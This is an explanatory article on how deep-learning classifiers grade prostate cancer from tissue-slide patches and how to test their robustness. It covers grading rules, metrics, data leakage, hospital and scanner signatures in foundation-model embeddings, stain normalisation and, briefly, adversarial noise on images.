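# Testing deep learning classifiers for prostate cancer grading: rotation, image variation and adversarial attacks

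## How a classifier turns tissue patches into a prostate cancer grade

To grade prostate cancer, a pathologist examines stained tissue under a microscope and judges how far the tumour has lost the orderly glands of a normal prostate. Donald Gleason, an American pathologist, devised the grading system in the 1960s, and revised versions still strongly influence whether doctors treat a cancer or monitor it. The workload is large because more than two million men have a prostate biopsy each year in the European Union and the United States, according to the 2025 study protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*.

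Over the past decade, research groups and companies have trained deep neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, to do this grading on digital scans. Most of these systems cut the scan into small squares called patches, run a network on each, and combine the results into one grade. The same tissue gives a different image if a technician lays the slide at another angle, scans it slightly out of focus or stains it more darkly. A person with access to the image file can also alter it on purpose. How much these changes matter to the patient depends on how the system gets from patches to a grade.

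### From tissue core to patches

A urologist usually takes 12 to 18 cores, thin cylinders of tissue, from different zones of the prostate. A pathologist needs between 20 minutes and more than an hour to report them, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026). The laboratory embeds the cores in blocks of paraffin wax and cuts very thin slices. *Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (Cornford, Tilki and colleagues, 2026), the current European guideline, recommends cutting each block at three levels so that small tumours are not missed. A technician stains the slices with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that colour cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink, and a scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image of a gigabyte or more.

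An image that size is too big for a network to process at full detail, so software cuts it into patches. In *Leveraging Whole Slide Difficulty in Multiple Instance Learning*, Arrivat, Peyret and colleagues (2026) used a typical method to prepare 2,914 prostate slides. One network separated tissue from empty glass. The software then cut the tissue, at fivefold magnification, into non-overlapping patches of 224 by 224 pixels, each a little under half a millimetre across. Each slide yielded between 68 and 1,187 patches. Higher magnification would show the nuclei better, but a patch might then hold only part of a gland, and Gleason grading depends on how the glands are built and arranged.

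### Patterns, scores and grade groups

Pathologists now use three Gleason patterns. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025), in *Current grading of prostate cancer*, describe pattern 3 as separate, well-formed glands. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed, fused, or merged into a sieve-like sheet of cells (cribriform growth). Pattern 5 has almost no glands, and the cancer grows mostly as single cells, cords or solid fields.

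The Gleason score is the sum of two pattern numbers. On a biopsy, these are the most common pattern and the highest of the others. If the core holds only one pattern, the pathologist doubles it. A core with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5 therefore scores 3+5=8. In a surgically removed prostate, a higher pattern must make up at least 5% of the tumour to count towards the score, so the same percentages would give 3+4=7, with a note about the pattern 5.

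Since 2014 pathologists have also sorted the scores into five grade groups. The table lists these groups alongside Cornford and colleagues' advice on active surveillance, in which doctors keep testing the patient and give curative treatment only if it becomes necessary.

| Grade group | Gleason score | Active surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3+3=6 or lower | First option if other risk factors are low |
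| 2 | 3+4=7 | Selected men only |
| 3 | 4+3=7 | Excluded |
| 4 | 8 (4+4, 3+5 or 5+3) | High-risk disease, not a candidate |
| 5 | 9 or 10 | High-risk disease, not a candidate |

The decision depends largely on how much pattern 4 the pathologist finds. For grade group 2, Cornford and colleagues give the example of a suitable man with less than 10% pattern 4, few positive cores and a low level of prostate-specific antigen, the protein that blood tests for this cancer measure. Other programmes, such as the large PRIAS surveillance study, are less strict. PRIAS sets no limit on the percentage of pattern 4 in grade group 2, as long as the biopsy shows no cribriform growth or cancer inside the ducts, but it stops surveillance once a man reaches grade group 3.

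Grading a cancer too high or too low can harm the patient. In pooled trials that the guideline cites, men who had their prostates removed were about four times as likely to become incontinent as men under observation, and 2.7 times as likely to have erectile dysfunction. But in the ProtecT trial, the cancer spread within 15 years in 9.4% of men under monitoring and 4.7% of those who had surgery, although about 97% of men in each group had not died of prostate cancer. Biopsies can also lead to the wrong grade because the needle misses the worst tissue. *Gleason Pattern 4 Burden and Adverse Pathology in ISUP Grade Group 2*, published in October 2026, reports that 21.3% of 127 men with grade group 2 biopsies turned out to have grade group 3 or higher at surgery.

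### Networks that classify a patch

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three by three pixels, across the patch. Each filter produces a map of where a particular feature occurs, perhaps an edge or a dark spot the size of a nucleus. Later layers combine these maps to detect larger structures, such as the rim of a gland, and the last layer produces a probability for each class. Arvaniti, Fricker and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Gleason grading of prostate cancer tissue microarrays via deep learning*, built an early grader this way, with benign tissue and Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 as its four classes. They used tissue microarrays, slides that carry small spots of tissue from many patients, rather than needle biopsies. They developed the model on 641 patients and tested it on 245 others. Of the five network designs they tried, a very small one intended for mobile phones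 did best, probably because a larger network would have memorised such a small training set.

A vision transformer divides the patch into tiles, for instance 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each tile into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every tile's list with information from all the other tiles, using weights that the network computes from the tiles' content. The network can therefore combine information from opposite corners of a patch in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only its own neighbourhood. Neither design in its standard form guarantees rotation invariance, which means giving the same output when the patch is turned.

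Many recent graders use a pathology foundation model, usually a vision transformer pretrained on a very large number of tissue patches without diagnostic labels. The model converts each patch into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the patch. A team building a grader can keep this model fixed and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. This classifier may be a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers. This approach greatly reduces the labelling needed, but a flaw in the foundation model can pass into every grader built on it. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) cites some evidence of one such flaw, from research in which the embeddings of leading foundation models still carried traces of the site that a slide came from.

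### Counting patterns

The simplest way to grade a core is to count the patches assigned to each pattern. Suppose a network labels 100 patches in a core as tumour, 60 of them pattern 3 and 40 pattern 4. The score adds the most common pattern to the highest, so the core scores 3+4=7, which is grade group 2.

If a slight loss of focus causes the classifier to label 11 of the pattern 3 patches as pattern 4, the count becomes 49 pattern 3 patches and 51 pattern 4 patches. The core's score then changes from 3+4=7 to 4+3=7, which is grade group 3. The flip rate, the share of patches whose predicted class changes, is only 11%, but a man who might have qualified for surveillance under the PRIAS criteria no longer does.

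Whether a core's grade group changes depends on the direction of the flips and the starting mix of patterns, as well as the flip rate. In a core of 100 patches split 60 to 40, if 11 patches go from pattern 3 to pattern 4 and 11 others go the opposite way, 22% of the patches have flipped but the split is still 60 to 40. A core that starts at 80 to 20 needs 31 one-way flips before its grade group changes.

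A core made up entirely of pattern 3 has no such margin for error. *The 2019 International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) Consensus Conference* (van Leenders, van der Kwast and colleagues, 2020) confirms that on biopsies a higher pattern enters the score whatever its extent. The society has kept this rule since 2005, and *The Precision Paradox in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (May 2026) states it unchanged. So if 3 of 100 pattern 3 patches are misclassified as pattern 4, the core goes from 3+3=6 (grade group 1) to 3+4=7 (grade group 2). Under a literal reading of the rule, one misclassified patch is enough to change the grade. If that patch is classified as pattern 5, the score becomes 3+5=8 (grade group 4), which is high-risk disease.

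Mistaking pattern 4 for pattern 3 affects the grade much less than the reverse error. Pathologists leave pattern 3 out of the score when it makes up less than 5% of a tumour, so three false pattern 3 patches in a core of pattern 4 do not change the grade, whereas three false pattern 4 patches in a core of pattern 3 can raise it.

If a network mislabels 1% of pattern 3 patches as pattern 4, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pattern 4 among 100 pattern 3 patches is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Developers therefore tend to require a minimum amount of a pattern before counting it, as Arvaniti and colleagues did with an area threshold. Requiring at least five patches lowers the chance in this example to about 0.3%. Real errors are not independent, however, because patches from one core share a stain and a scanner. Many patches in a core can therefore be mislabeled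 together, enough to pass the threshold.

A threshold also discards real tumour and departs from the reporting rule, but there is a case for using one. van Leenders and colleagues cite a study in which patients with under 5% pattern 4 in any core fared about as well after surgery as patients with 3+3. They also advise restraint in grading high-grade spots smaller than a millimetre, which is two or three patches in a row at the patch size Arrivat and colleagues used. Anyone testing a grading system needs to know its threshold, since a low one makes the grade unstable and a high one hides small areas of worse cancer.

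### Letting a second network weigh the patches

Counting requires a class for every patch, and pathologists have to outline regions by hand to teach a network those classes. Multiple instance learning avoids this by training on whole slides with one label each. A second, smaller network identifies which patches the label depends on.

In the attention-based version, the first network turns each patch k into an embedding h_k. The second network gives that embedding a raw score s_k, and the software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

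a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The slide's embedding is the weighted average z = Σ_k a_k h_k, and a final classifier assigns the grade from z. Because the weights depend exponentially on the raw scores, a few patches can receive most of the weight. If one patch among 100 has a raw score of 5 and the other 99 score 0, it receives 148/(148+99), or 60%, of the weight.

Weighting patches suits a disease in which one bad gland can decide the grade, but the model can give too much weight to the wrong patches. Arrivat and colleagues show a slide with a 3+3 cancer that a standard model of this type classified as benign, with most of the weight on irrelevant patches. They then gave more importance during training to slides on which an expert and a non-expert pathologist had disagreed. The new version put its weight on the patch with the cancerous gland and classified the slide correctly.

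The counting rules do not directly apply to such a model. A tester cannot know in advance whether 11 flipped patches, or even one, will change its output. The tester has to alter the patches and run the whole system again.

### Three measures of accuracy

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three cancerous patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC can stay the same even when a classifier's decisions change, which matters for robustness. If a new scanner adds 0.1 to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the benign patch that scored 0.5 now scores 0.6 and counts as cancer under a fixed cut-off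 of 0.55.

F1 is calculated from the labels a model assigns. Suppose a core has 40 true pattern 4 patches and the model labels 50 patches as pattern 4, of which 36 are correct. Its precision is 36/50, or 0.72, and its recall (the share of true cases it found) is 36/40, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.80. With several classes, researchers average the F1 values, often weighting each class by its size, which gives a rare class little influence. Arrivat and colleagues tested systems that had to name the highest pattern on a slide. With one foundation model, their standard systems reached weighted F1 scores of 75% to 82%, but on pattern 5, the most dangerous class, the same systems were right on only 47% to 55% of slides.

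Quadratic weighted kappa compares two sets of ordered grades, corrects for chance, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance:

κ = 1 − (observed squared differences) / (squared differences expected by chance)

Suppose a model grades ten cores, two in each grade group, and matches the pathologist on nine. If its one mistake is to call a grade group 2 core a 3, the squared grade differences sum to 1, compared with 39 expected by chance, and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.97. If the mistake is to call a grade group 1 core a 5, the sum is 16, compared with 40 expected by chance, and kappa drops to 0.60. Plain Cohen's kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, is 0.875 in both cases. Different types of kappa are therefore not comparable, though articles often quote them side by side.

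Aggregating patch predictions can also raise agreement with pathologists. On individual patches, Arvaniti and colleagues measured a quadratic kappa of 0.55 between their model and one pathologist and 0.49 with another, compared with 0.67 between the two pathologists. For the score of a whole tissue spot, the model reached 0.75 and 0.71, compared with 0.71 between the pathologists. Many patch errors had cancelled out or fallen below the threshold. However, their score was the sum of the two most widespread patterns, which is less sensitive to patch errors than the biopsy rule.

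### How far pathologists disagree

A model's kappa means little without the kappa between human graders, which varies widely. In *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading* (2022), four pathologists graded 425 biopsies. The quadratic kappa was 0.89 between the two specialists in urological pathology, 0.69 between the two general pathologists, and only 0.50 to 0.59 between specialists and generalists. A central review of 96 biopsies, cited in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, found full agreement in 72%, and most disagreements were over pattern 3 versus pattern 4. In the study by Arrivat and colleagues, the expert and the non-expert disagreed on the worst pattern in 18.3% of slides.

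Pathologists disagree most often at the boundary that treatment depends on. When a model's label changes on a borderline patch, there may therefore be no reliable label to check it against. The change still counts as a fault because the tissue is the same, but it may be impossible to tell which label was wrong.

### The PANDA challenge and after

The usual benchmark for Gleason graders is the PANDA challenge of 2020, a public competition that drew 1,290 developers. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, released 10,616 biopsies from the Netherlands and Sweden for training. They reran 15 of the teams' algorithms on biopsies the developers had never had access to. Most leading teams ran a convolutional network on a sample of patches, joined the features and predicted the grade group directly, using only the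 slide's grade as a training label. All 15 teams averaged several models.

The algorithms agreed with specialist pathologists at an average quadratic kappa of 0.931 on new biopsies from the same two centres. Kappa was 0.862 on outside biopsies from the United States and 0.868 on those from Europe. On a subset of 237 American cases, the algorithms performed about as well as general pathologists, scoring 0.828 against 0.820, a difference well within chance.

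The averages don't show that the algorithms raised false alarms far more often than they missed cancers. On the American set, a representative algorithm found 98.6% of cancers but correctly cleared only 75.2% of benign biopsies, down from 92.9% on slides from the centres that supplied the training slides. It raised about 63 false alarms among 254 benign biopsies, usually by calling benign tissue grade group 1. Bulten and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the training slides and the new ones, and to cut-offs that the teams had tuned on European data alone. Their study also assessed individual biopsies rather than whole patients, and a single pathologist set the reference grades for the external European set.

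Developers have since moved to larger training sets and foundation models. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Mulliqi and colleagues built and validated a system on more than 100,000 cores from 15 centres in 11 countries and compared it with graders based on foundation models. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison for patients in the Middle East, a population largely absent from PANDA.

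Results from clinical use look more modest. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), the AI and the pathologists agreed on grade group at a Cohen's kappa of 0.5 at one hospital site and 0.4 at another. These values are far lower than PANDA's, but the study appears to have counted a difference between grade groups 4 and 5 as a full disagreement, and its own pathologists reached only 0.63 among themselves in a baseline exercise. Cornford and colleagues accept that grading algorithms can match experienced specialists, but ask for more extensive, prospective validation before routine use.

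### Ordinary variation and deliberate attack

The slides in these studies came from routine laboratory work, where rotation, weak focus, a darker stain or a different scanner can alter an image without regard to the model. A tester can collect examples of these changes and report how often the grade changes. Their effects often partly cancel. If such a change flips one patch in ten in each class of the 60-to-40 core, six patches go up and four come down, leaving the core at 58 to 42 with the same grade. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the change for its effect on the model, typically by computing faint noise to add to the pixels, so every flip can go in the same direction. Eleven flips are then enough to change the grade of the 60-to-40 core, and one may be enough for the core of pure pattern 3. In an attention-based model, the obvious target is a patch that already has most of the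 attention weight. Average results on ordinary scans don't estimate this worst case, and a model that withstands such noise can still fail on a blurred slide, so ordinary variation and deliberate attacks need separate tests. Unlike blur, an attack also requires a motive and access to the image files.

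## Testing on new patients, scanners and hospitals

If a Gleason classifier is tested on patches from the same men whose biopsies were used to train it, its measured accuracy can be far higher than its accuracy on new patients. A tester should therefore ask how the team divided its slides between training and testing before checking anything else, including the effects of blur or rotation.

### Patients on both sides of the split

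Teams usually hold back part of their data, often a fifth, for testing. If they shuffle all the patches and divide them at random, almost every patient ends up in both the training and test sets, a problem called data leakage. Dividing by slide still splits most patients, because each man supplies a dozen or more cores. If a man has 12 slides and each has a one-in-five chance of going into the test set, the chance that he appears in both sets is 1 − 0.8^12 − 0.2^12, or about 93%. His cores often carry the same tumour and usually the same batch of stain, so a classifier can get a test patch right by matching it to his training patches instead of using the shape of the glands.

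In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by training the same kind of network twice, once with patches divided at random and once with each patient's patches kept together. The hardest task was assigning patches from 82 breast tumour patients to one of eight tumour types. Test accuracy was 94.0% with the random division and 64.4% with the division by patient. The gap was smaller in easier tasks. Accuracy at telling benign from malignant breast tumours fell from 99.4% to 92.4%, and accuracy at recognising which of 11 organs a patch came from barely changed. Recognising the patient helps a network little when the tissue itself is easy to classify. Pathologists disagree about the boundary between Gleason patterns 3 and 4, so prostate grading is probably closer to the eight-type task, though none of these patients had prostate cancer.

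Later papers often cite this study for its abstract's claim that leakage inflates scores by up to 41%. That number does not appear in the results, but it matches the relative drop in the Matthews correlation coefficient on the eight-type task, from 0.922 to 0.541. This coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The largest drop in patch accuracy was 34 percentage points. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) gives the abstract's figure as 41 percentage points instead of 41%.

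Bussola and colleagues also ran a control that shows where the extra accuracy comes from. They gave each patient a random label, applied it to all of that patient's patches, and trained again. The labels were now unrelated to the tissue, so a sound test should give a coefficient near 0. On the benign-or-malignant task, the coefficient was −0.065 when no patient had patches in both the training and test data. It rose to 0.354 when patches were divided at random, because the network had learned which patches belonged to which patient. A team can run the same check on its own pipeline with some extra training.

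### Patch, slide, patient, hospital, scanner

Images can share an origin at five levels, and leakage can occur at each. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* describes a lung cancer model whose apparent performance fell sharply when Oner and colleagues kept all of each patient's slides on the same side of the split. At the institution level, Howard and colleagues could identify which institution had supplied a slide, with an AUROC of up to 0.998. They proposed keeping all of an institution's patients on the same side of every split.

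Splitting data by patient also separates slides and patches, but splitting by hospital may not separate scanner models. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted embeddings from the foundation model Phikon-v2 for lymph node patches from five Dutch medical centres. The three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, and the two with other scanners each formed their own. Someone who trains on two of these three centres and tests on the third is testing on a new hospital but not a new scanner model, and could easily read too much into a good result.

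The number of independent cases also falls at each level. A test set of 30,000 patches from 60 men at one hospital provides 60 independent cases for testing performance on new patients, but only one for testing performance on new hospitals.

### Nine slides from PANDA

Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, measured how much accuracy a Gleason classifier loses on a slide that was not in its training data. They used 546 biopsies from the PANDA challenge, which trained pre-medical students had relabelled in detail and an experienced pathologist had checked. Only nine slides, from nine patients, met the quality criteria and had more than 30 patches each of benign tissue, pattern 3 and pattern 4. These slides supplied 2,770 patches.

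Seven foundation models turned the patches into embeddings. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gave each test patch the most common label among the five training patches with the most similar embeddings. This classifier has almost nothing to train, so its errors mostly reflect the embeddings. Ebbert and Della Corte measured accuracy within slides by training on 80% of a slide's patches and testing on the other 20%. They measured accuracy across slides by training on eight slides and testing on the ninth, repeating this until each slide had served as the test.

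They also tested how well the embeddings could be used to identify which of the nine slides a patch came from. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The differences in the table were recalculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Within slides | Across slides | Difference | Slide identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 0.796 | 0.597 | 0.199 | 90.3% |
| UNI | 0.767 | 0.519 | 0.248 | 84.6% |
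| Virchow | 0.715 | 0.508 | 0.207 | 80.7% |
| Phikon | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.269 | 84.6% |
| UNI2 | 0.715 | 0.476 | 0.239 | 85.0% |
| Virchow2 | 0.718 | 0.472 | 0.246 | 81.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.722 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 85.0% |

Every model did worse on unseen slides, and the slide a patch came from could be identified from every model's embeddings. The size of the loss is harder to interpret because half of the patches are pattern 4. A classifier that labeled every patch pattern 4 would average 46.4% accuracy across the nine slides, and the six general-purpose models scored only 47 to 52%. In the within-slide test, labeling each patch with the most common class on its slide would give 55.4%. About nine points of the difference between the two tests could therefore come from identifying a patch's slide, without recognizing Gleason patterns.

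Because the 58 pattern 5 patches all come from one slide, they also distort the results, though less. When that slide is the test slide, the classifier has no pattern 5 examples to compare them with, so it must get them all wrong, which is 27% of the slide's patches. Unless Ebbert and Della Corte left those patches out, this lowers each model's cross-slide average by up to three percentage points.

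HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, came first on both measures. Ebbert and Della Corte suggest that organ-specific models may suit this task better. But HistoEncoder also received patches of 512 by 512 pixels, while the other models received 224 by 224 at the same magnification. Its patches covered five times as much tissue, enough to take in whole glands, and this alone might explain its lead.

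The paper gives Virchow2's gap as 0.202, but its two accuracies differ by 0.246. If the gap is right, the cross-slide accuracy should be 0.516, not the printed 0.472, which is also Phikon-v2's figure. Ebbert and Della Corte use Virchow2's low score to argue that a model can encode slides and hospitals weakly and still grade poorly on new slides. At 0.516, Virchow2 would score higher than its predecessor, Virchow, and the argument would lose its main example.

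They also conclude that HistoEncoder's 59.7% accuracy falls below the lower bound of agreement between pathologists, which they give as a kappa of 0.43 to 0.67. Accuracy and kappa can't be compared directly, and 0.597 is not below 0.43 anyway. If the model predicts each class about as often as it occurs, its accuracy corresponds to an unweighted kappa of roughly 0.36, which would be below the pathologists' range. The conclusion may therefore be right, but the pathologists' figures come from other studies on other slides.

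All nine slides came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The benchmark tests new patients at a known hospital, and its results do not measure performance at a new hospital or on a new scanner.

### Measuring a hospital's signature

Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way, and the differences remain visible in the embeddings. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared the strength of this signature with that of the disease. They took 2,000 patches from five cancer types (prostate was not among them) and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings to each one. Their robustness index adds up two counts over all patches and divides one by the other:

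R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

If an average patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, R is 30/40, or 0.75. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. The centre signature also caused errors. When Phikon-v2's embeddings led to the wrong cancer type, the closest misleading neighbours came from the test patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

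Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre add one to the top and one to the bottom of this ratio. They pull R towards 1 without revealing which influence is stronger. PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in June 2026, leaves them out. It counts only neighbours with the same biology from another centre (SO) and neighbours with different biology from the same centre (OS):

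RI = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS)

Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 neighbours, of which eight are tumour from A, two are tumour from B and one is normal tissue from A. The eight are not counted because they match the patch in both tissue type and hospital, so the patch contributes two points out of three. This index runs from 0 to 1 and balances at 0.5, so its values cannot be compared with the earlier ratio's. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, PathoROB covers about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. The 20 foundation models in the study identified a patch's hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy, and all of them had robustness deficits.

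Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a flaw in the newer index too. A patch whose nearest neighbours all share both its biology and its centre contributes nothing, and the index silently drops it. On PathoROB's lymph node dataset, only 10 to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different patches. Grisi and colleagues replaced the count with a distance. For each patch they take the mean distance to the five nearest SO neighbours (d_SO) and to the five nearest OS neighbours (d_OS), and compute

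margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A patch at a distance of 0.3 from different tissue in its own centre and 0.2 from matching tissue elsewhere has a margin of 0.2. The margin is negative when the different tissue is closer. Every patch gets a score, so a tester can look at the worst cases as well as the average. On the lymph node patches, Virchow2 tied for the best median margin among 20 pathology models, but 13% of its patches had a margin of zero or below.

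The same team also ran a test on prostate biopsies, which is more relevant to Gleason grading than the lymph node results. They drew 1,000 biopsies from PANDA, 250 benign and 250 cancerous from each of its two centres, Radboud and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. They tested four foundation models that produce one embedding per slide. The embeddings predicted the centre with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) of 0.987 to 1.000, and cancer with 0.716 to 0.971. Only one model, PRISM, had a positive median margin.

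Grisi and colleagues then assembled 3,000 biopsies, divided evenly between benign tissue and the five grade groups. All four models had negative median scores, from −0.09 to −0.47. By this measure, a grade group 2 biopsy was typically closer to a biopsy of another grade from the same centre than to a grade group 2 biopsy from the other centre. MOOZY had the best score, but it may be inflated because the model's pretraining data included PANDA slides.

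### When the signature changes a diagnosis

An embedding that identifies the hospital a slide came from can be harmless, but it becomes a problem when the hospital also predicts the label in the training data. For example, if a referral hospital sends mostly grade groups 4 and 5 and a screening centre sends mostly grade group 1, a classifier trained on both would learn to associate one laboratory's shade of pink with high-risk cancer.

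Researchers measure this overlap with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. With two hospitals and two equally common classes, if hospital A supplies 75% of the cancer slides and 25% of the benign ones, V is 0.5. Testers can measure how much a model relies on the shortcut by training it repeatedly on sets of the same size with increasing V, and testing it each time on slides where hospital and label are unrelated.

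Grisi and colleagues did this with a simple classifier on the prostate embeddings. Averaged over the full range of V, the classifier lost 24.5% of its above-chance accuracy with embeddings from the model Prov-GigaPath, 18.9% with TITAN, 7.8% with PRISM and 6.5% with MOOZY. They also tested the classifier on 324 prostate biopsies from a Middle Eastern collection, where the Prov-GigaPath version detected cancer with a balanced accuracy of only 0.548, close to guessing, even when its training data contained no shortcut.

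The signature still affects predictions that combine many patches. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran the same kind of experiment on complete multiple instance learning systems, with six foundation models and four sets of slides from skin, breast and lung cancer. Balanced accuracy generally fell as V rose. The choice of foundation model made a large difference. Averaged over all levels of V and all four datasets, attention-based systems reached 85.0% with CONCH, which its developers trained on images and text together, and 67.3% with KAIKO, which uses images alone. The choice of second network made a smaller difference. The attention-based type beat a transformer-based one for five of the six models, by 1.2 points on average over all six. Each task had two classes and two centres, so the results show that the bias can affect a slide's diagnosis,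 but not how much it would change a Gleason grade.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. The results were encouraging for UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. In Grisi and colleagues' test, however, TITAN's embeddings identified the centre of every prostate biopsy. Both results would make sense if a detectable hospital signature does harm mainly when the training labels vary with it, although the difference in organ and task could also explain them. A tester should therefore ask the developer for a table of grade groups by hospital in the training data.

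### Scanning the same slides again

When a classifier performs differently at two hospitals, the cause is hard to isolate because the patients, the stain, the scanner and the pathologists who set the reference grades all differ. If a laboratory scans the same glass slides on two scanners, the tissue and the stain stay the same, so any change in the grade comes from the scanning. This test needs no reference grade, because the classifier should give a slide the same grade on both scans, whatever the correct grade is.

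Two public collections use this design, but neither tests Gleason grading. PLISM contains consecutive tissue sections from 46 organs, stained in 13 ways and imaged on seven scanners. SCORPION contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five devices. Filiot and colleagues used SCORPION to test whether a foundation model could find the same piece of tissue in another scanner's images, among near-identical neighbouring patches. H-Optimus-0 scored about 0.91 out of 1 on this task. On PLISM, its embeddings seemed to shift by roughly the same amount and in the same direction from one scanner to the next, which suggests that a simple correction might remove part of the effect.

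For a prostate grader, the useful measures are the flip rate and the number of cores whose grade group changes. The most informative cores are those near a grade boundary, such as one with a 60-to-40 split of patterns 3 and 4, or one that is entirely pattern 3. A tester should also scan some slides twice on the same machine to see how much the grade varies without a change of scanner. If none of 100 rescanned cores changes grade, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%.

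### What stain normalisation repairs

Stain normalisation recolours every image to resemble a reference slide. The Macenko method, a common version, first computes how much light the dyes absorb at each pixel in each colour channel. This is the optical density, −log10(I/I0), where I is the light that came through the tissue and I0 is the light through bare glass. A pixel that lets through 10% of the light has a density of 1, and one that lets through 1% has a density of 2.

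Densities add up, so twice as much dye gives twice the density, and each pixel is approximately a mixture of two fixed colours, one for haematoxylin and one for eosin. The software estimates those two colours from the image and calculates how much of each dye is in each pixel. It then replaces the two colours with those of the reference slide, rescales the amounts of dye and converts the result back to an ordinary image.

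Stain normalisation corrects a darker or pinker stain and some of the colour difference between scanners. It cannot restore sharpness, undo image compression, or change how thickly the laboratory cut the tissue. It can also tint the wrong structures when a patch has very few nuclei, because the software has little haematoxylin from which to estimate the dye's colour. Estimating the dye colours from the whole slide instead of from each patch reduces that risk.

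Ebbert and Della Corte found that much of the signature does not depend on colour. After they converted every patch to greyscale, the slide could still be identified from the embeddings with high accuracy. Normalisation and other stain adjustments changed the cross-slide accuracy of Phikon and Phikon-v2 by less than 2.7 points. In the PathoROB work, Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a correction to the embeddings, but this did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

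Correcting the embeddings can even make results worse. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a method from genetics that estimates how each centre shifts and scales the embedding values, then reverses those changes. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of foundation model, second network and dataset, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. A likely reason is that when one hospital sends most of the cancers, its average embedding contains some of the cancer signal, so subtracting that average removes some of the signal too.

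When a classifier's accuracy falls at a new hospital, current evaluations rarely show which property of the stain caused it, according to Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026). In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, they propose simulating stains with known, measurable properties.

### Retraining the foundation model

Another option is to adjust the foundation model itself. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models to make them less sensitive to scanner and stain differences. Every model improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81, and its embeddings of images from the five Dutch centres, none of which had supplied fine-tuning data, now grouped by tissue instead of by centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*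 (2026) reports that a related approach improved every model, with gains from 0.048 to 0.366. On one dataset, however, neighbouring embeddings shared a class slightly less often than before.

Fine-tuning for robustness barely changed Gleason grading performance. On PANDA slides, the quadratic weighted kappa rose for five of Filiot and colleagues' models and fell for the other five, and all ten finished between 0.951 and 0.970. Phikon-v2 had scored 0.959 before fine-tuning, despite having one of the worst robustness indices in the group. This is probably because PANDA's public slides come from two centres, and a grader trained on both loses no accuracy by recognising which centre a slide came from. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the fine-tuning in prostate cancer. A better test would train a grader on one centre's biopsies and measure its kappa on the other's, before and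 after fine-tuning.

### Biopsies and surgical specimens

A classifier trained on sections of surgically removed prostates may fail on needle biopsies, and vice versa. A biopsy core is only about a millimetre wide, so many of its patches include an edge where the needle cut through a gland. Surgical sections are broader and have few such edges, so a network trained on them might misclassify a cut gland as a poorly formed one, which is a feature of Gleason pattern 4.

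The grading rules for biopsies and surgical specimens also differ, because the 5% minimum for a higher pattern applies only to surgical specimens. Tissue with 97% pattern 3 and 3% pattern 4 is grade group 2 on a biopsy but grade group 1 in a removed prostate. A network trained on whole-slide grades of surgical specimens learns to ignore small areas of pattern 4, so on biopsies it would place some men in grade group 1 who belong in grade group 2. A network trained on biopsies would make the opposite error on surgical specimens.

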